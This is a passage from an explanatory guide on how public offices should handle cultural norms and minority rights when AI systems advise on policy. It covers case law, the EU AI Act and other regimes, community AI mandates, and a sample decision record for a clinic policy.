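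This comes close to giving legal force to an external preference, because it lets some people's wishes about a stranger's clothing limit what she wears. The majority replied that the face matters in social life and that the penalties were light. The two dissenting judges thought the majority had sacrificed concrete individual rights to an abstract principle. In 2018 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that the same French law violated two women's freedom of religion. An official who finds *S.A.S.* in an AI-drafted briefing should therefore read it as one court's decision to leave the matter to France, not as a finding that such a ban is justified.

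The margin of appreciation protects national communities from having to follow one European standard. Its weakness is that a country's tradition is usually the majority's, so the people who lose are often a minority who had hoped an international court would help them.

### Exemptions and reasonable accommodation

An exemption keeps a general rule but excuses people whose norms it burdens. Reasonable accommodation is the related duty to adjust a rule for someone unless doing so would cause undue hardship. Women-only hours at a swimming pool are an example of accommodation.

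In 2001, Gurbaj Singh Multani, a Sikh schoolboy in Montreal, dropped his kirpan, a ceremonial dagger, in the schoolyard, and the school authorities eventually forbade him to bring it to school. Canada's Supreme Court overturned the ban in *Multani v Commission scolaire Marguerite-Bourgeoys* (2006). It ruled that he could wear the kirpan if he kept it in a wooden sheath, sewn into cloth under his clothes, and let staff check it. The judges noted that in the hundred years Sikhs had attended Canadian schools, there had been no reported violent incident involving a kirpan. The court treated the religious norm as a protected interest and used the evidence about risk to judge how much respecting it would compromise safety.

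Exemptions work best when the person who asks for one also bears the consequences. In *Wisconsin v Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, two years before the law allowed. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had heard from only one of the children. A child who might have wanted to leave the community and become an engineer had no say in an exemption granted for her parents' beliefs. A similar problem would arise if the health office exempted families from a rule that lets women get care without permission.

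### Community-specific law in India

Some countries let groups live under different laws. Federalism does this by territory, so a region's laws apply to everyone who lives there, including local minorities. Religious personal law applies to people according to their religion, wherever they live in the country. In India, Hindus, Muslims, Christians and Parsis have separate rules on marriage, divorce and inheritance. Under Muslim personal law, a daughter generally inherits half as much as a son.

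Letting each religious community keep its own family law protects a minority from having the majority write that law. In India, this arrangement disadvantaged Shah Bano, a Muslim woman in her sixties whose husband divorced her in 1978. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that he had to support her under a general law that applied to people of every religion. Muslim organisations protested against the ruling as interference, and in 1986 parliament passed an Act that appeared to limit a husband's duty of support to about three months after a divorce. Legislators had listened more to the community's most prominent spokesmen than to the women concerned.

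Judges later restored some protection for Muslim women. In 2001 the Supreme Court interpreted the 1986 Act as requiring a husband to provide, within those three months, for his former wife's future, and in 2017 it struck down instant divorce by a husband's triple declaration. But Indian courts have long hesitated to test uncodified religious law against the constitution's fundamental rights.

People can sometimes opt out of religious family law. In 2023 C. Shukkur and Sheena Shukkur, a Muslim couple in Kerala who had been married for decades, married again under India's secular marriage law so that their three daughters would inherit everything. Under Muslim personal law, the daughters would have shared two thirds and the rest would have gone to Shukkur's brothers. This choice belongs to the parents, so a daughter whose parents prefer the religious rule can't use it to claim an equal share.

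A single civil code would avoid this problem, and India's constitution names one as a goal. The state of Uttarakhand passed its own code in 2024 but exempted recognised tribal communities. Supporters believe such codes advance equality for women, while many Muslims fear that the Hindu majority will present its own family norms as neutral. The same code can do both, so an official needs to examine each rule separately.

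### Group vetoes in Northern Ireland

Power-sharing gives named groups a guaranteed part in government and often a veto. Under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, members of the Northern Ireland Assembly designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. Certain decisions need support from both main blocs. They can pass with the support of 60% of all members voting, including at least 40% of the unionists and 40% of the nationalists. Thirty members can also sign a petition of concern, which makes any vote require support from both blocs.

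The negotiators wanted to stop a unionist majority from dominating nationalists, as it had for decades. The veto also blocked same-sex marriage in November 2015, when a narrow majority of the Assembly voted for it but too few unionists did. The Democratic Unionist Party had lodged a petition of concern, which meant the motion needed cross-community support. Gay people in both communities had no such veto. The UK Parliament legislated for same-sex marriage in 2019, and since 2022 a petition has needed signatures from more than one party.

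Some votes in the Northern Ireland Assembly require 60% support overall and at least 40% from each of the unionist and nationalist blocs. Members who designate as "other" count only towards the 60%, so their votes matter less on the most sensitive questions. Power-sharing can also bar people outside the named groups from office. Bosnia's constitution reserves the presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, and in *Sejdić and Finci v Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against a Roma and a Jewish citizen. Power-sharing governments can also collapse when a large party withdraws. Two such withdrawals left Northern Ireland without a functioning executive for about five of the seven years to February 2024.

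A group veto protects whatever the group's elected representatives decide to defend, whether or not it deserves protection. This might be a language, a flag or a rule about other people's marriages.

### Consultation with Indigenous peoples

International law entitles Indigenous peoples to more than ordinary public consultation. The International Labour Organization's Convention 169 (1989) requires states to consult them in good faith about measures that affect them directly, with the aim of reaching agreement. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), which is not itself binding, refers to their "free, prior and informed consent".

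Ecuador let an oil company explore on the land of the Kichwa people of Sarayaku, in the Amazon, without consulting them. The company buried more than a tonne of explosives there for seismic surveys. In 2012 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Ecuador had violated the people's rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity. The ruling protected their relationship to the land and required consultation to begin early, follow their own ways of making decisions and aim at agreement.

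Governments and Indigenous peoples often disagree about whether consultation includes a right to refuse. In *Haida Nation v British Columbia* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court said that the duty to consult about land claims not yet proven does not give Indigenous peoples a veto. Without a veto, a government can consult them and still proceed over their objections. A veto would prevent this, but much would then depend on who gives or refuses consent.

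Canada also shows how this can go wrong inside a group. In 1992 the federal government paid four national Indigenous organisations to take part in constitutional talks. The Native Women's Association of Canada argued that men dominated these organisations and that it should have equal funding. It feared that self-government would leave women without the protection of Canada's rights charter. The Supreme Court rejected its claim in 1994.

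Where Indigenous peoples govern themselves, their norms can be a source of law. The Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to the children of women who did. When Julia Martinez challenged the rule, the United States Supreme Court held in 1978 that federal courts could not hear her claim, partly because outside judges might damage the tribe's ability to govern itself. This concern is serious given how American governments had treated tribes, but the ruling meant Martinez could appeal only to the authorities whose rule she was contesting.

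### Minorities inside minorities

The table compares the arrangements by what they do with a norm and who may go unprotected.

| Arrangement | Role of a local norm | Mainly protects | May leave exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights and proportionality | Evidence and protected interest | Individuals, including dissenters | People who cannot reach a court |
| Margin of appreciation | Evidence of national tradition, often a reason to defer | National communities | Minorities in that country |
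| Exemptions | Protected interest | Members who want to follow the norm | Children and dependants |
| Community-specific law | Source of law | The community as a whole | Members who reject its rules |
| Group vetoes | Protected interest, if representatives defend it | Named groups | Other groups and internal dissenters |
| Indigenous consultation or consent | Protected interest, or source of law under self-government | Indigenous peoples | Members whom leaders do not represent |

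Exemptions, community-specific law, group vetoes and Indigenous consent mainly protect groups from domination by a national majority. Community-specific law poses the greatest risk to minorities within the group because it applies to members whether or not they ask for it. An exemption that an adult requests for herself poses much less risk. Individual rights protect a dissenting daughter well against her own community, but they are weaker protection against the national majority, whose judges may apply them with little understanding of that community.

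Countries can combine these protections, but it matters which takes priority. South Africa applies customary law only as far as its constitution allows, and Convention 169 protects Indigenous customs that are compatible with human rights. Both make group autonomy subject to rights. India has hesitated to test religious law against fundamental rights, which leaves a gap in this limit on group autonomy.

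An office should tell its AI adviser which arrangement governs the decision. Wang and Suresh found that a model may assume another country's rules if the brief leaves this out. The same half share could be one fact among many in a South African briefing and binding law in an Indian one.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The arrangements above apply whether or not an official uses AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for the use of AI itself, most of them for uses it classes as high-risk. A public body has to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most of these systems. *Article 27*, as the European Commission publishes it, requires the body to describe:

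- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific harms they might suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the body will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The body then reports the results to a regulator. The assessment should help reveal harm to a particular cultural group. But none of the six items covers which values the system's objective contains or who chose them, so an office could complete every item without recording that its tool gives privacy zero weight.

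This duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by that date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) cites critics who say the delay would encourage companies to release risky systems early.

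The more important limit is that the European Union's *Annex III*, which lists the high-risk uses, doesn't mention forecasting a policy's effects, summarising a consultation or recommending a policy to a minister. The uses it does list include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and healthcare, assisting judges and influencing elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list as exhaustive, but they were still a draft in early September, according to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026).

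Under the Commission's draft, a use listed in the Act does not become low-risk just because the system only advises and a human decides. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's claim to care benefits. The case handler makes the decision, but the system is still high-risk because its answers materially influence that decision.

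In the clinic example, an AI system that ranks individual women for a limited number of home visits would almost certainly be high-risk under the Act, while one that recommends the consent rule in design Z for the whole district would not be. The classification here depends on whether the AI evaluates a particular person, and a recommendation about a general rule doesn't, even though it can affect far more people. If the office later adapts the model to handle applications, it will need to recheck the classification.

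Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, argue that the EU AI Act wholly or partly overlooks AI in law-making, including tools that sort consultation responses or assess a policy's likely effects. The Act's list of high-risk uses has a heading for "democratic processes", but the uses under it concern courts and elections. The Commission can add new uses only under existing headings, and Rangone and Megale doubt that drafting laws would fit under any of them. The 2026 amendments did not change this list.

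Some of the Act's other duties may apply to policy advice, but they are weaker. For example, a body that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Almost any official report would qualify for that exception. Rangone and Megale prefer European codes of conduct to separate national rules, which might conflict. Such codes could extend the fundamental rights assessment to law-making on a voluntary basis. A voluntary code is easier to adopt than an amendment to the Act, but the offices that most need one may be especially unlikely to sign it.

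The 2026 amendments let organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, where strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias in AI systems that are not high-risk. This could allow, but would not oblige, an office to check whether its consultation software misreads responses from a religious minority, provided other data would not be enough and the office follows the Act's safeguards.

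### Duties beyond the EU

The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first binding international treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention covers public authorities' use of AI that could interfere with any of these, and requires states to assess and manage the risks. It isn't limited to a fixed list of uses, so it could cover an AI system that distorts a public consultation.

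The treaty is broad but imprecise, because each state decides how to carry out its duties. It had 21 signatories by mid-June 2026, but it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The EU ratified it in May, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no date of entry into force for the EU at that stage. A resident could not have relied on the treaty to challenge a clinic policy.

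Canada has had a more concrete duty since 2020. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) credits Canada with pioneering the algorithmic impact assessment, which makes an agency evaluate a system's risks and document how it will reduce them before using the system. Federal officials answer a long questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter safeguards, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The agency must also publish the results. The requirement covers systems that only support an official's decision, but the decision has to be an administrative one about a client, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. Neither this requirement nor the EU's list covers general policy advice.

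UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021, is the most explicit about culture. It asks governments to respect diversity throughout an AI system's life, to avoid restricting people's choice of lifestyle and belief, and to assess effects on cultures and languages. The Recommendation is broad enough to cover AI that advises on policy, but it is not binding. Under UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity (2001), nobody may invoke cultural diversity to infringe human rights, so a ministry could not cite UNESCO's support for diversity to defend a consent rule that denies women care.

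Open Rights Group, which campaigns for regulation of public-sector AI in the United Kingdom, complains in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* that there are no effective and coherent mandatory rules to make such AI respect human rights. Its complaint is more that the law is incoherent than that there is none. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different sexes, races and religions. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a police force had breached this duty by not properly checking whether its facial recognition software was biased. Because the duty covers policymaking as well as individual decisions, it could apply to the use of an AI adviser that AI-specific laws don't cover.

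For now, the strongest legal checks on AI-assisted policy advice are often older ones, such as equality duties, consultation law and constitutional rights. They apply to a ministry's decision, and a court may never learn that an AI system shaped it unless the ministry has kept a record.

### Separate AI mandates for each community

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes that communities set their own binding rules for AI. Sahoo worries that AI could gradually take over the production and selection of culture without people noticing, because their preferences would change along with it. A single set of rules written by a dominant culture would make this worse. The proposal concerns systems with wide cultural reach, such as AI companions, rather than policy advice, but an office that uses an AI adviser could face similar demands.

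Sahoo proposes permanent citizens' assemblies, with members chosen by lot from each cultural community. Groups such as Indigenous peoples and linguistic minorities would have guaranteed seats in proportion to their "cultural stake" instead of their share of voters. The assemblies would issue mandates that regulators must incorporate into their standards. A mandate binding several communities would need a supermajority. Where values conflict, AI systems used mainly within one community would follow that community's own mandate, and a community could opt out of a general one. Courts could review mandates for compliance with fundamental rights.

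Assemblies chosen by lot have advantages over leaving the matter to a developer in California or a national majority. They could include young women whom a council of elders would ignore, and they would regularly reconsider their mandates. Sahoo acknowledges that asking for "the values" of a community can fix in place an identity that its members dispute, and that organised interests may capture an assembly.

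However, the proposal resembles India's personal laws and shares their main weakness, because the opt-out belongs to the community. If an assembly of 40 people from one community needs a two-thirds majority to require that an AI health adviser tell married women to ask their husbands first, the mandate needs 27 votes. It passes if 28 members agree, even if all 12 young women object. Their presence ensures that others hear them but doesn't protect them, and judicial review helps only if one of them can bring a case. The Shukkurs could at least leave a community's rule as individuals.

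Membership is also hard to define. A Minangkabau Muslim has two sets of inheritance norms, and a district clinic serves several communities. Someone would have to decide which mandate applies to a mixed marriage and how to measure a cultural stake. These are old problems in personal law, but with a mandate for AI, people also may not know which version is advising them.

In policy advice, separate mandates for each community would blur the line between predictions and criteria. The number of women who will attend a clinic does not depend on which community commissioned the forecast. If one version of the model predicts 50% attendance under design Y and another predicts 35% because its mandate discourages home visits, at least one forecast is wrong. A community could reasonably set the language, the examples and the considerations that an options paper must include, but it should not be able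 to change the forecast. Communities also cannot each have their own answer when the minister has to choose one design for everybody.

A safer version would let individuals choose among community settings and a common one, privately and for each use. Every setting would have to protect a minimum set of rights and include information about other views and users' legal rights. Assemblies could publish votes by age and sex, so that outsiders could see when a mandate rests on the votes of people it does not restrict. Nobody has tested either version, and Sahoo presents the framework as a starting point. For an ordinary ministry, its most useful element may be a smaller proposal that officials be required to respond in writing to what a community's members say about values that are hard to measure.

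### The decision record

Few AI-specific laws cover policy advice, so an office should keep its own record of how norms and values influenced a decision. It should settle the values, like the voting rule, before it sees how the options rank. The table shows a fictional record for the clinics.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Design Y, female staff and home visits, for one year |
| Norm used | Many husbands expect wives to ask permission before seeing a nurse |
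| Evidence for the norm | Survey of 400 women and 300 husbands, with attendance records |
| Role of the norm | Predictor only, because it lowers Y's expected reach from 65% to 50% |
| Roles considered and rejected | Decision criterion, because the norm restricts women who did not agree to it |
| Values chosen | Reach as many women as possible, and never require a husband's consent |
| Who chose them | The health minister, after a public council debate |
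| What the AI did | Forecast reach and drafted the options paper, with model version and prompts attached |
| What staff changed | Replaced the AI's forecast with pilot results and added family conflict as a risk |
| Losses and dissent | Most residents preferred Z, and some families feel that the office has bypassed them |
| Review and appeal | Review after 12 months, with the appeal routes below |

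Each entry should be specific enough to dispute. A resident who read "Cultural factors were taken into account" could not tell whether the office had used the permission norm to plan home visits or to justify a consent rule. A norm used in two ways needs two entries, each with its own reason. The office should publish the record without anything that could identify a respondent, which takes care in a village where only three women answered the survey.

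The route for a complaint should depend on what it disputes. Someone who thinks the forecast is wrong should be able to send evidence to an official who did not prepare it and get a written answer by a fixed date. A complaint that the minister chose the wrong values is political and belongs with the council or parliament. A claim that the policy breaches a right should go to a court or an equality body, and the record should name the law involved. A woman turned away by a clinic needs a quick appeal about her own case, whatever happens to the policy.

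The people with the most reason to appeal may find it hardest to do so. An appeal form at the district office is of little use to a woman who needs permission to leave home, so a visiting nurse should be able to take her complaint privately and pass it on without her name.
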